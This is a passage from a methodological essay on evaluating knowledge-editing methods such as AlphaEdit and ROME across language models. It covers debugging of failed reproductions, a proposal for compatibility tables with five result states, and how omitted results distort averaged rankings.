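Fusing matrices does not change what a model computes. Stacking matrices $A$ and $B$ and multiplying the stack by $x$ gives $Ax$ on top of $Bx$, the same numbers as two separate multiplications. The matrix that AlphaEdit edits also isn't fused in Phi-3, and K S and Hariharan confirmed that the code could find it. They may still have edited the wrong layer for a reason unrelated to fusion, since they chose the layer by a rule and did not run causal tracing on Phi-3.

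The score before editing is more informative. Phi-3 scored 46.35, while the other seven models scored between 8 and 22. Its specificity was 54.46, which is close to random guessing between two answers. After "The capital of France is", it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.000140 and "Berlin" 0.000168. Yet when K S and Hariharan prompted it with bare subject names, it wrote fluent and factually coherent text. This suggests a fault in the test rather than a lack of knowledge in the model.

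Their diagnostics point to a possible cause. They checked that Phi-3's tokenizer adds no start token, but the printout shows "Paris" as two tokens, numbers 29871 and 3681. In the Llama 2 vocabulary, on which Phi-3-mini's is based, 29871 is a lone space. If the script tokenizes the full sentence in one go and the answer separately, "Paris" would be one token in the sentence but two in the answer. The script would then measure the probability of a space where "Paris" belongs, and the probability of "Paris" one position too late. Both probabilities would be tiny and their order more or less arbitrary, as in the figures above. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the code could check it in minutes by printing both lists of tokens. K S and Hariharan raise another possibility, that Phi-3 expects a chat format because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

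Either way, the positive control failed, so the Phi-3 row does not show that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3. This is an inference from the paper's tables. K S and Hariharan note that the scores are at chance level, but their conclusion still lists Phi-3 among the architectures where the technique fails. Phi-3's drop from 2.15 to zero on zsRE could indicate damage, but the other unedited models score 11 to 41 on that test, so it probably wasn't working on Phi-3 either.

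### What 45% means on Gemma-2

Gemma-2's first scores were close to zero because of the start token described earlier. After K S and Hariharan corrected the scoring, the positive control passed. The unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.200 and "Berlin" 0.000136, and its CounterFact scores looked like those of the healthy models. After editing, its efficacy was 45.25%.

The efficacy score does not show that nearly half of the edits worked. If 37% of them had worked perfectly and the rest had changed nothing, efficacy would have been about 45%, but specificity would have stayed near 86 instead of falling to 55. On zsRE, where guessing scores almost nothing, the same share of working edits would have raised the score from 10.85 to about 44, but it fell to 0.43.

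All three CounterFact scores ended up within about five points of 50, where they also fall when a model's answers no longer depend on the question. The edits most likely damaged the model, and efficacy rose only because it had started so far below 50. The scoring may still be partly at fault, since unedited Gemma-2 scored much lower on zsRE than the smaller Llama3.2-1B.

K S and Hariharan attribute the failure to the normalisation after Gemma-2's feed-forward block. Let $m$ be the output of the block and $\delta$ the change that the edit makes to it. In Llama the hidden state moves by $\delta$. In Gemma-2 it moves by

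$$N(m + \delta) - N(m)$$

where $N$ divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The new value therefore arrives at the wrong size and in a somewhat different direction. As an account of why new facts don't take, this is plausible.

Normalisation explains the damage less well. If an edit leaves $m$ unchanged for a protected key, it leaves $N(m)$ unchanged too, so normalisation alone can't harm a perfectly protected fact. K S and Hariharan argue that the protection of old facts may not survive the normalisation, but the 31-point drop in specificity needs a further cause, such as large updates that affect protected keys because the null space is only approximate.

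Two experiments would test the explanation. The first is to search for the new value directly at the output of the edited matrix, before the normalisation, so that the formula's target is a value the matrix can output. If efficacy and zsRE then recover, normalisation was the cause. The second is to repeat the edits on the first Gemma, which has the same kind of tokenizer and activation function but no normalisation at that point. Fang and colleagues published a result for that model in an appendix, which can be used for comparison.

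### Two findings to leave open

K S and Hariharan could not reproduce the published fluency and consistency scores. Their fluency scores were 8–15% lower than the published ones. The gap in consistency was much larger, although *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) reports values for AlphaEdit close to the original ones.

| Consistency | Llama3-8B | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
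|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, Fang and colleagues | 24.14 | 31.88 | 29.74 |
| Unedited, K S and Hariharan | 3.55 | 2.89 | 14.90 |
| AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues | 32.40 | 39.38 | 42.08 |
| AlphaEdit, K S and Hariharan | 3.44 | 2.57 | 15.44 |
| AlphaEdit, *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* | 28.66 | 38.62 | 39.51 |

Most of the gap from the published scores exists before any edit, so editing can't be its main cause. K S and Hariharan suspect that the text-generation function is at fault, because it starts every text in a batch at the length of the shortest prompt, which may misalign the stored activations of longer prompts. When they switched to the standard function and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited models came closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text.

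That leaves two possible explanations for the gap, a second software fault or real damage to the model's writing. The results in *Rethinking Residual Distribution* suggest a software fault, as does the consistency of 30.98 that *EvoEdit* (2025) reports for AlphaEdit. Neither is conclusive, because their experiments may have differed in other ways. For example, *Rethinking Residual Distribution* found an efficacy of only 88.89% on Llama3-8B. K S and Hariharan rightly report the gap as unresolved.

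The other puzzle concerns longer runs, in which K S and Hariharan made up to 10,000 edits. The sentiment scores below come from one of their tests of general ability.

| Edits | GPT-J, CounterFact efficacy | GPT-J, sentiment | Llama3-8B, CounterFact efficacy | Llama3-8B, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.70 | 0.75 | 7.80 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 99.80 | 0.81 | 99.25 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 48.28 | 0.77 | 49.02 | 0.86 |
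| 10,000 | 97.83 | 0.55 | 69.35 | 0.38 |

GPT-J seems to collapse at 5,000 edits and then recover. If the final score covers all 10,000 facts, at most 217 of them failed, so at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 must have succeeded by the end. Fewer than half of those had succeeded at the halfway point, and nobody edited them again afterward.

The sentiment scores don't fit a collapse at 5,000 edits either. Both models still did well on the sentiment task at 5,000 edits, when their CounterFact scores were at chance level, and did worse at 10,000 edits, when their CounterFact scores had recovered. All four models in this experiment had an efficacy of 48–49% in the 5,000-edit evaluation, and a fault in that evaluation would explain these results better than a real collapse.

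K S and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery may be an artefact, but they still conclude that 5,000 edits is the threshold beyond which performance drops steeply. Llama3-8B's general abilities do decline after that point, with MMLU falling from 0.52 at 5,000 edits to 0.19 at 7,000, but the CounterFact series is poor support for a threshold. The next step is to score the saved 5,000-edit weights again with both tests. If nobody saved them, the report should give the whole series and call it unexplained.

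### When the software was at fault

Some failures that researchers attributed to a method came from a few lines of code in its implementation. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) investigated single ROME edits that each broke a model. Several groups had observed such edits, which seemed to rule out ROME for sequential editing. Gupta and colleagues found nothing in the method's mathematics that would produce them, so they compared the published formula with the published code.

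The formula uses ROME's averaged key for the subject, $\bar{k}$, throughout. The code used it in some places and the key of the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others. The denominator of the update changed as a result:

$$\text{formula: } \bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\bar{k} \qquad\qquad \text{code: } \bar{k}^{\top}C^{-1}k_o$$

The first expression is always positive, because $C^{-1}$ is positive definite. The second can be close to zero if the two keys differ enough, and dividing by it then produces a very large update.

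*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently identified the same fault and measured it. On GPT2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. Using the averaged key throughout kept the worst value to 71.

After 5,000 sequential edits on GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues measured an efficacy of 62.43% with ROME's original code and 97.92% with the corrected code. Specificity was still only 59.52%, and they acknowledge that the model continues to degrade over long runs. Sequential editing with ROME therefore has a real limit, but a bug was partly responsible for its results in earlier comparisons that used the original code.

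Yang and colleagues also worked out why only some edits triggered the collapse. In the edits that collapsed GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was almost always a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can't attend to anything before it, and its activations differ from those of later tokens. Llama and Mistral didn't collapse because their tokenizers put a start token in front of the subject. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too. A researcher who had compared only the model families might have concluded that Llama's architecture was more robust.

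On GPT2-XL, the correction stopped the model from collapsing but exposed a second fault. Efficacy on the affected facts was 5.19%, because the edit used keys with text in front of the subject and the test used none. Adding random text in front of the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%, although generalization was only 16.88%.

Such bugs can survive for a long time in shared libraries. In November 2024, the developers of EasyEdit, a widely used collection of editing methods, announced that they had fixed computational bugs in ROME and MEMIT, and they updated a published results table because the scores had improved. But Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, still reproduced the collapse when they ran ROME on GPT2-XL through the same library. An edit that moved China to Antarctica multiplied the model's perplexity by 50. Edits with a longer subject, or with the subject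 in the middle of the prompt, did not cause such harm.

Interpretability code has similar problems. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that the layers of Llama and Qwen have returned a single tensor (an array of numbers) since version 4.54 of Transformers, the standard library for running open models. Before that, they returned a tuple, a list whose first item is that tensor. Older scripts take the first item of the output, which used to give the activations of every text in the batch but now gives only those of the first text. The script may still run without an error, and a steering method might then appear to have stopped working on Llama. Dumas's own library caught the change on the first day because it runs checks whenever it loads a model.

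### An order for the search

The cases above suggest starting with the checks that take the least work, and ordering the steps so that none relies on something a later step could overturn.

1. **Run the positive control.** Score the unedited model on the same prompts, with the same script, and look at a few facts it must know. If it can't tell Paris from Berlin, stop and repair the test. For a probe or an SAE, the equivalent is a property that earlier work has reliably found in that model.
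2. **Reproduce a published cell.** Run the method on a model for which its developers reported scores, in the same software environment as the new model. K S and Hariharan did this, which is how they found the problem with generated text. A mismatch here has nothing to do with the new architecture.
3. **Check the scoring and the tokenizer.** Print the tokens of a full sentence and of its answer, and confirm that the script reads the probability at the right position. Try answers of one token and of several, and try a batch of one. If the scores change with the batch size, suspect the padding or the stored activations.
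4. **Check that the edit goes where it should.** Confirm the name and shape of the matrix, then make a single edit and measure its effect in three places: at the output of the matrix, in the hidden state after the layer, and in the probability of the answer. On Gemma-2, the first measurement should match the plan and the second should not, which would point to the normalisation within minutes.
5. **Give the new model the same tuning budget** as the models on which the method succeeded.
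6. **Test the suspected cause.** Change that one thing and nothing else, and write down beforehand what the scores should do if the explanation is right.

Researchers should also run the first four checks on at least one model where the method succeeded, because bugs can produce good scores too.

Researchers replace the last step with an argument more often than any other step. Gupta and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did carry it out. They changed the key, and the collapse disappeared. K S and Hariharan did it for Gemma-2's start token but not for its normalisation. Some causes need more than one experiment. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses controlled ablations, which vary one component at a time, to test whether AlphaEdit preserves old knowledge because of the projection, the cut-off or the strength of its regularisation (the penalty on large updates). Until researchers know which component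 preserves old knowledge on Llama, it is premature to blame a broken projection for a failure on Gemma-2.

### Equal tuning

The reproduction of AlphaEdit favours the old models because default settings suit the models on which the developers tuned them. The three original models ran with the developers' settings, while the five new ones ran with settings based on the depth rule. K S and Hariharan describe no search over layers, cut-offs or regularisation. The rule worked on Qwen2.5 and reasonably well on the small Llamas, so it isn't a bad rule, but a failure on Gemma-2 with those settings doesn't show that no settings would work.

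How much a failed search rules out depends on its size. Let $q$ be the share of all reasonable configurations that would work. If a researcher draws $n$ of them at random and all fail, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is

$$q_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Configurations tried, all failed | Upper bound on the share that works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

One failed configuration rules out almost nothing. Twenty failures make it unlikely that working settings are common, though a narrow range of good ones could still exist. This inference assumes that the configurations were drawn at random from a stated range, so the report should give that range. For example, with function vectors on Mistral, a search limited to 50 attention heads would have failed regardless of the number of configurations tested.

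For a locate-then-edit method, the layer is the most important setting to search, and causal tracing is an uncertain guide to it. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris through three wordings on GPT2-XL and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These are single examples from a demonstration of their tool, but they are a reason not to choose a layer from one prompt. It is safer to make trial edits at several depths, on records outside the test set, and keep the layer with the best scores. The search should also extend beyond the usual 15–30% of the depth, because Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of 48 in GPT2-XL, which is at 38%.

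For AlphaEdit, the next setting to check is the cut-off. Before tuning it, a researcher can calculate $s/(1+s)$ for a hundred new facts on both Llama and the model where AlphaEdit failed. If the typical share is 95% on Llama and 10% on the other model, the projection is blocking the edits. A higher cut-off may then help, though it would reduce specificity somewhat.

Rival methods need equal tuning too. If MEMIT is tested on Gemma-2 with the same 20 configurations and fails in the same way, the cause is probably something the two methods share. If MEMIT succeeds, the projection becomes the most likely cause. This comparison might narrow down the cause of the Gemma-2 failure more than any argument about architecture.

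A small team can compare models fairly with only five configurations each, as long as it reports that number and limits its claim accordingly. It misleads readers to try fifty configurations on the models where the method works and only one on those where it fails.

### When the search stops without an answer

Researchers can't trace every failure to its cause, and it is reasonable to stop at a deadline set in advance. If they haven't found the cause by then, they should not present the most plausible explanation as if it were established. "AlphaEdit is incompatible with Gemma-2's normalisation" sounds like a finding, and later papers may cite it as one, even if nobody has tested it.

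The report should state the scores before and after editing, the checks that passed and failed, the configurations tried, and the software versions. It should list the explanations that the researchers tested separately from those they only suspect. For Gemma-2, a fair summary of the published evidence would be:

> After 2,000 edits with one configuration, CounterFact scores were near chance and zsRE efficacy had fallen from 10.85 to 0.43. The unedited model passed the positive control on CounterFact. We suspect the normalisation after the feed-forward block caused the failure, but we have not tested this. We did not search over layers or cut-offs, or run MEMIT for comparison.

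For Phi-3 it would be shorter:

> We could not evaluate AlphaEdit on this model. Before editing, our test did not distinguish true answers from false ones, and we have not found out why.

Saving the edited weights, or at least the random seed and the order of the edits, lets someone else continue to look for the cause of the failure. A result like GPT-J's 48.28% at 5,000 edits can be impossible to explain without the weights, though it may take an hour with them.

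## Recording results in a compatibility table

The two summaries above each cover one method on one model. Someone who wants to edit Gemma-2 would first have to find them, possibly in the appendix of a paper about something else. A compatibility table collects such results in one place, usually with methods along one side and models along the other, so that a reader can look up a particular combination. It also shows which combinations nobody has tried. Several software libraries publish such tables or lists, but what an entry means differs between libraries.

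### What the entries in existing tables mean

EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, has a compatibility table on its front page. In a copy from 3 June 2026, the table lists 19 methods against eight model families, and 83 of the 152 cells have a tick. The heading is "Current Implementation", so a tick means that the library supports the combination, not that the method works well with those models. Knowledge Neurons has a tick for all eight families, but further down the page its efficacy on zsRE with Llama-2-7B is 28.95%, compared with 92.45% for ROME.

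The 69 blank cells are harder to interpret, because the table has no key. AlphaEdit has ticks only for the GPT series and Llama, the families in its original paper. Its Qwen cell is blank, although K S and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit did very well on Qwen2.5-3B. They used the AlphaEdit developers' own code, so the blank may only mean that EasyEdit has no AlphaEdit settings for Qwen yet. Phi and Gemma, the families with the bad results, have no column.

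The columns have also become coarser. A May 2024 copy of EasyEdit's front page, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, had separate columns for GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which now share one. The older page also listed three methods that the library did not support and one that it supported only partly, with software compatibility given as the reason. A one-sentence explanation like this is more informative than a blank cell.

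Dumas records support differently in nnterp, a library that gives the internal parts of different models the same names. Each time a user loads a model, the library checks four things:

- The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
- The attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves the causal order of the computation.

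Dumas also lists 26 model classes that passed testing, where a model class is the code that runs every model of one design. A separate list names four of these classes, for which access to attention probabilities is unfinished, so a user has to read both lists. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 are on the main list, so a script can read and change their activations, but a steering method may still have no useful effect on them. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. Models that share a class can also respond differently to the same method. Llama 1 and Llama 2 run on the same class, but DoLa helped only Llama 1.

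Seth and colleagues grade the search algorithms in their library, CircuitKIT, instead of the models. The six "stable" algorithms have been tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The seven "research" algorithms have been validated only on GPT-2, with the single task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They also grade the library's support for changing weights. Besides the three model families in their own experiments, the library has entries for Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon, which they describe only as "structurally complete".

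Seth and colleagues call an algorithm "stable" based on how widely they tested it, which is little indication of how well it performs. ACDC, a stable algorithm, found 2 of the 15 attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying out the GPT-2 task, while the best algorithm found 10. ACDC also took 55 minutes, while the other five each took at most two and a half minutes. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor scores to their protocol, which forced ACDC's results into a fixed number of components.

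In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) give the shortest record of this kind, a list of 16 tested architectures from BERT to Qwen3. They wrote automatic tests for every function of their library and also ran it on hand-built models to verify that its explanations were correct. That goes further than checking shapes, but correct explanations of hand-built models don't show that the explanations of Qwen3 are correct.

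### Three claims and five states

An entry in a compatibility table can mean one of three things: the code runs on the model, the measurement is valid (the test can distinguish success from failure on this model), or the method meets a stated criterion. A tick from EasyEdit means the first. The checks in nnterp cover the first and part of the second. A user deciding whether to apply a method needs the third, which depends on the other two.

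The second claim is the easiest to overlook. Seth and colleagues build it into their main score, which measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's score on the normal prompt, and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ is its score on a prompt altered to remove the behaviour. $y_{\text{circuit}}$ is the score on the normal prompt with only the circuit intact and the rest of the model disabled or overwritten. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour completely scores 1. But if the full model can't do the task, it scores about the same on both prompts, so the denominator is close to zero and $F$ can be almost any number. In that case, or if the denominator has the wrong sign, CircuitKIT reports the score as invalid instead of giving a number.

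CircuitKIT can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red before a search starts, partly by checking whether the model already answers enough of the questions correctly. An editing library could do the same with the unedited model's scores, and would then have stopped at Phi-3 before making any edits.

A missing number can also indicate a good result. When Seth and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of components of the same size, they could not give a ratio for 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task because the random set had scored zero or less. The circuits outperformed the random sets most clearly in these seven cases. Seth and colleagues marked the cells with a dagger and explained what it meant. If they had left the cells blank, readers might have mistaken the results for failures.

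Five states are enough to keep the three claims apart:

| State | When it applies | What the cell should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Works | The measurement is valid and the method meets the criterion | Scores before and after with their uncertainty, number of edits, tuning budget, software versions, link to logs |
| Fails the criterion | The measurement is valid and the method misses the criterion | The same, and which part of the criterion it missed |
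| Does not run | The code stops with an error or can't handle the architecture | Software versions, error message, time spent on porting, link to logs |
| Measurement invalid | The test fails a control on this model, or its results contradict each other | The failed check and its score, software versions, link to logs |
| Not tested | Nobody has scored the combination | The reason, if there is one, and whether the code runs |

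Every cell except "not tested" also needs a date and the exact checkpoint. The name of the model family is too vague, since a result on Llama-3.2-1B may not hold for Llama-3-8B. The tuning budget matters most for failures. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can use the logs to check it and change it.

"Fails the criterion" covers edits that have no effect and edits that damage the model, and the scores before and after the edit show which happened. "Not tested" is the default and includes combinations that run but that nobody has scored. A tick without a score in the EasyEdit table would therefore become "not tested, code runs", which is all the tick means now.

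### AlphaEdit on eight models

The reproduction by K S and Hariharan is detailed enough to fill one row of such a table, shown vertically here to fit the scores. The criterion, taken from the example registration for method X, requires efficacy to rise by at least 60 points, generalization to rise by at least 40, and specificity to fall by no more than 10. It omits the limit on fluency because the fluency scores in this study are in doubt.

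| Model | State | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Works | +84.1 | +78.0 | −7.7 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Works | +84.2 | +70.0 | −4.0 ± 0.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Fails on specificity | +77.4 | +70.2 | −12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Fails on specificity | +91.5 | +82.8 | −20.5 ± 0.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fails on specificity | +86.3 | +77.3 | −20.7 ± 0.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | Fails on specificity | +76.5 | +70.0 | −25.2 ± 0.9 |
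| Gemma2-2B | Fails on all three | +32.5 | +31.6 | −30.8 ± 1.0 |
| Phi3-3.8B | Measurement invalid | – | – | – |

The figures are percentage-point changes on CounterFact after 2,000 sequential edits. GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B ran with the settings that AlphaEdit's developers released. The ± is one standard error, calculated as if the scores before and after editing were independent. It is probably too large, because both scores use the same facts, and it doesn't cover variation between runs. K S and Hariharan promise to release their code once a venue accepts the paper, so the field for logs has to stay empty until then.

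AlphaEdit works on only two of the eight models by this criterion, though K S and Hariharan regard it as a success on six. The count is low entirely because of the 10-point limit on specificity. With a limit of 15 points AlphaEdit works on three models, with 25 on five, and with 30 on six. Even the specificity that Fang and colleagues published for Llama3-8B, 67.88%, would miss the 10-point limit by a wide margin. The criterion was also written for 1,000 edits, so it is stricter at 2,000. A user who only wants to insert facts might reasonably choose 25 or 30 points, but a researcher who picked the limit after seeing these scores could get any count from two to six.

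The right entry for Phi-3 is "measurement invalid". Under the example registration, a model is excluded if it prefers the true answer on fewer than 70% of the CounterFact prompts before editing. Phi-3 preferred it on about 54%, and the other seven models on 78–92%. K S and Hariharan instead count both Phi-3 and Gemma-2 as failures of AlphaEdit, and write that the evaluation operates correctly on Phi-3 but the edits have no effect. The cells for Phi-3's changes are deliberately empty because its specificity fell by only 4.8 points, which a reader might mistake for a pass.

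Gemma-2 passes the same control with 87%, once the scoring allows for its start token. It then misses all three limits by at least eight points, many times the standard error, so "fails the criterion" is correct. It is better to record this failure with the settings used than to write "not tested", even though AlphaEdit was developed on other models and might do better on Gemma-2 with more tuning. More tuning is always possible, so almost any failure could be relabelled "not tested" for that reason. The suspected cause, Gemma-2's normalisation, should stay out of the cell until someone has tested it.

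These entries all apply to 2,000 edits and could change with a different number of edits. GPT-J's specificity has fallen by 21.2 points at 10,000 edits, so it fails there. Its scores at 5,000 edits are unexplained, so the safest entry is "measurement invalid" until someone scores the weights again.

### Where compatibility tables mislead

Entries go out of date. The instructions on EasyEdit's front page still list four kinds of supported model "so far", although the table on the same page has eight columns. Ticks can also depend on software versions that the table doesn't show. ROME has the same tick for the Mistral and Llama families, but editing Mistral requires version 4.34.0 of the Transformers library, while using ROME on Llama3-8B requires 4.40.0.

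The obvious remedy is to put a date and version in each cell and repeat the test after every release. nnterp comes close to this because its checks run on the user's computer with the user's own versions. But scoring an editing method takes much more compute than checking shapes. According to EasyEdit, running MEMIT on Llama-2-7B takes 33 GB of GPU memory, and a full row of the table would need a similar run for every model. It would take less compute to repeat 100 edits after each release and rerun the full test only if the scores have changed.

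A threshold can hide how close a result was. With a 25-point limit on specificity, Llama3.2-1B would miss the limit by 0.15 points, much less than its standard error, and would get the same entry as Gemma-2. The choice of measure can matter even more than the threshold. When Seth and colleagues tested a circuit in Gemma-2-2B by overwriting the rest of the model with activations from the altered prompt, the circuit reproduced the behaviour completely, scoring 1.000. When they set the rest to zero instead, it scored 0.244. With a threshold of 0.5, the table entry could be "works" or "fails" depending on which score the researchers used.

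Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 loses information in the same way. One circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored −0.35, which means the circuit alone pushed the model below its score on the altered prompt. Clipping would have changed this to 0, the same score as a circuit that reproduces nothing. Printing the unclipped scores with their uncertainty and naming the measure would fix all these cases, but it makes the table wide and slow to read. Researchers may therefore prefer to keep only the states in the paper and put the scores in a downloadable file.

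Readers also tend to take a tick as a recommendation, which even good editing scores would not justify. Llama3.2-3B would count as a success under the 25-point limit, but K S and Hariharan report that its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, collapsed within the first few thousand edits. Replacing ticks with words such as "code runs" or "met the criterion at 2,000 edits" would prevent some misunderstandings, but readers could no longer scan the table at a glance. Adding a test of general ability to the criterion would prevent more, but someone would have to run that test for every cell.

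Finally, the people who fill in a table often have a product in it. Seth and colleagues compare CircuitKIT with six rival libraries, and one column counts how many of CircuitKIT's six evaluation methods each library offers. TransformerLens gets zero for all three stages of the work, although Seth and colleagues acknowledge that a user can program all three with it. Poché and colleagues likewise compare libraries by the steps of their own library's pipeline. Every entry may be accurate, but a library will do well in a table whose columns match its own features. Developers of editing methods have the same advantage when they choose the criterion and the models for an evaluation.

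Naming the person who ran the test for each cell takes little effort and lets readers discount the developers' own entries. It is better for outsiders to run the tests, but they know less about the method and may tune it badly, as may have happened with AlphaEdit on Gemma-2. The outsiders could send each failure to the developers before publication, give them two weeks to suggest better settings, and then run those settings themselves. This delays the table and makes extra work for everyone, so it is probably worth doing only for cells that readers are likely to rely on.

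### Whether tables reduce selective reporting

Neither the work on these four libraries nor the reproduction of AlphaEdit tests whether researchers report more of their failures when they have to fill in such a table. The case for the five states therefore rests on reasoning.

A table with a fixed list of models makes omissions visible. A researcher who tried Gemma-2 and got bad results can leave it out of a paper's text without anyone noticing. If the table has a Gemma-2 column, the researcher has to report the failure, give a reason for not testing, or lie. A table of ticks and blanks doesn't create this pressure because it has no way to record a failure. None of the 152 cells in the EasyEdit table could show that a method ran and did badly.

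A compatibility table only works if researchers can't choose its columns after running the experiments. Otherwise they can omit Gemma-2, and the table will still look more complete than an ordinary results table. The list of models therefore has to come from a registration or from an outside body, such as a conference that asks every editing paper to cover the same eight models. Authors could still enter "not tested" for most of them, and a column full of such entries might come to seem normal.

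A conference could test the idea by requiring the table from a random half of its accepted editing papers and comparing how many failures each half reports. Authors would have to learn of the requirement after submission, so that it couldn't influence which models they tried. If the papers with tables reported more failures, that would be fairly direct evidence for the idea, because nothing else should differ systematically between the two groups.

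## Summarising and ranking methods when results are missing

A compatibility table gives several scores for each method, and most papers average them into one score. Leaving just two cells out of that average can change which of two methods looks better.

### Four averages from one experiment

In the reproduction by K S and Hariharan, AlphaEdit's CounterFact efficacy after 2,000 edits was between 91.70 and 99.80 on the six models where it worked, 48.85 on Phi-3 and 45.25 on Gemma-2. The table shows four averages of these eight scores and the same four for zsRE.

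| Models in the average | CounterFact | zsRE | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three in the original paper | 99.5 | 95.7 | Do the published results hold up? |
| The six on which AlphaEdit worked | 97.9 | 94.1 | How good is AlphaEdit where it works? |
| All eight | 85.2 | 70.7 | What should one expect on a model picked at random from this list? |
| The five new ones | 76.6 | 55.6 | How well does AlphaEdit carry over to models outside the original paper? |

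Leaving out the two failures would raise the reported CounterFact score from 85.2 to 97.9, a gain of 12.7 points. On zsRE the gain would be more than 23 points. The gain is smaller on CounterFact because a ruined model still scores about 50 there.

The 97.9 is legitimate, but it only helps users who already know that their model resembles the six. No model scored between 49 and 91, so the 85.2 isn't typical of any of them. The last two rows also include Phi-3, whose score may be invalid because the test could not separate true answers from false ones even before editing. Without Phi-3, the CounterFact average rises from 85.2 to 90.4 for the full list and from 76.6 to 83.6 for the new models.

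### Bounds for the missing cells

Suppose a paper lists eight models but gives scores for only six. If $r$ of $M$ models have scores, with a mean of $m$ on a scale from 0 to 100, the missing cells can add anything from 0 to 100 points each, so

$$\frac{rm}{M} \;\le\; \text{full mean} \;\le\; \frac{rm + 100(M-r)}{M}$$

For AlphaEdit, with $r = 6$, $M = 8$ and $m = 97.9$, the full mean lies between 73.4 and 98.4. The interval is 25 points wide because a quarter of the cells are missing, and higher scores on the six reported cells would not narrow it. The bounds also depend on $M$, the number of models the researchers tried. If they dropped two models without mentioning them, a reader cannot calculate the bounds, which is another reason to take the list of models from a registration.

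Knowledge of the metric can narrow the interval. On CounterFact, unedited models already score above zero on efficacy. If editing did not lower efficacy, the unedited scores (46.35 for Phi-3 and 12.80 for Gemma-2) can replace the zeros, which raises the lower bound to 80.8. The same assumption would have been wrong on zsRE, where both models scored lower after editing. There, the lower bound using zeros was 70.6, almost exactly the real average.

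### A reversed ranking

Suppose a rival editing method, Y, scores 90 on all eight models. If AlphaEdit's paper reports six models and Y's reports eight, AlphaEdit appears to win by 97.9 to 90. When both report all eight, Y wins by 90 to 85.2. AlphaEdit needed an average of 66.25 on the two missing models to tie, and it averaged 47.05. A reader who has only AlphaEdit's six scores can still calculate the 66.25 and ask whether the method could plausibly have reached it.

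A common precaution is to compare methods only on models that both papers report. Here those are the same six models, and AlphaEdit again scores higher, 97.9 to 90. This comparison excludes Phi-3 and Gemma-2 because AlphaEdit did badly on them, so Y's success on those two models does not count. If Y's paper had also left out its failures, the comparison would include only models on which both methods work.

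Comparing methods only on the models they share does make the comparison fairer when some models are harder to edit than others and, for example, one team tested only easy models while another also tested hard ones. This holds only if the gaps have nothing to do with the results. Pohl and colleagues, for example, tested only GPT-J and GPT2-XL, partly because MEMIT's developers had published settings only for those two. Pohl and colleagues did not choose the models for their results, but MEMIT's developers may have published settings for models on which it did well.

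### Why a cell is missing

Medical researchers have a longer history with this problem. A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials, and some of those trials will have measured an outcome without reporting it. When the result influenced that decision, they call the effect outcome reporting bias. Saracini and Held (2025), in *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta‐Analysis*, use the standard statistical terms for missing data, which apply to editing experiments as follows:

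- Missing completely at random: the gap is unrelated to any score. A server fails on the night of the Gemma-2 run.
- Missing at random: the gap depends only on other things that the paper reports. A team lacks the memory for models above 4 billion parameters and leaves them out, whatever their scores would have been.
- Missing not at random: the gap depends on the missing score itself. A researcher sees 45.25 and drops Gemma-2.

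Averaging the reported results is safe in the first case but misleading in the last. Saracini and Held cite a study of 48 trials in which the odds of full reporting were 2.7 times as high for statistically significant benefits as for non-significant ones.

Accounting for missing results can greatly change a summary estimate. In *Effectiveness of interventions for hypertension care in the community*, a meta-analysis of Chinese studies, 40–49% of the studies lacked data on the outcomes of interest. Those with data showed an average reduction in systolic blood pressure of 13.7 mm Hg. When the researchers assumed no effect in the studies without data, the reduction fell to 6.9 mm Hg. That assumption is harsh if some of those studies did not measure blood pressure or did not report it.

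A reader can sometimes work out why a result is absent. In *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2010) first check that the reviewers did not exclude studies just because they lacked the outcome. They then record, for each study, whether they suspect selective reporting and why. In a model-editing paper, it would be suspicious if the code included settings for Gemma-2 and the paper reported fluency for that model but not efficacy.

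### Statistical corrections and their limits

Saracini and Held correct for selective reporting with a selection model, which includes the unreported results in the estimate. It chooses the average effect, and the variation between trials, that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{reported}} \log f(y_i;\theta) \;+ \sum_{\text{unreported}} \log \int f(y;\theta)\,\bigl(1 - w(y)\bigr)\,dy$$

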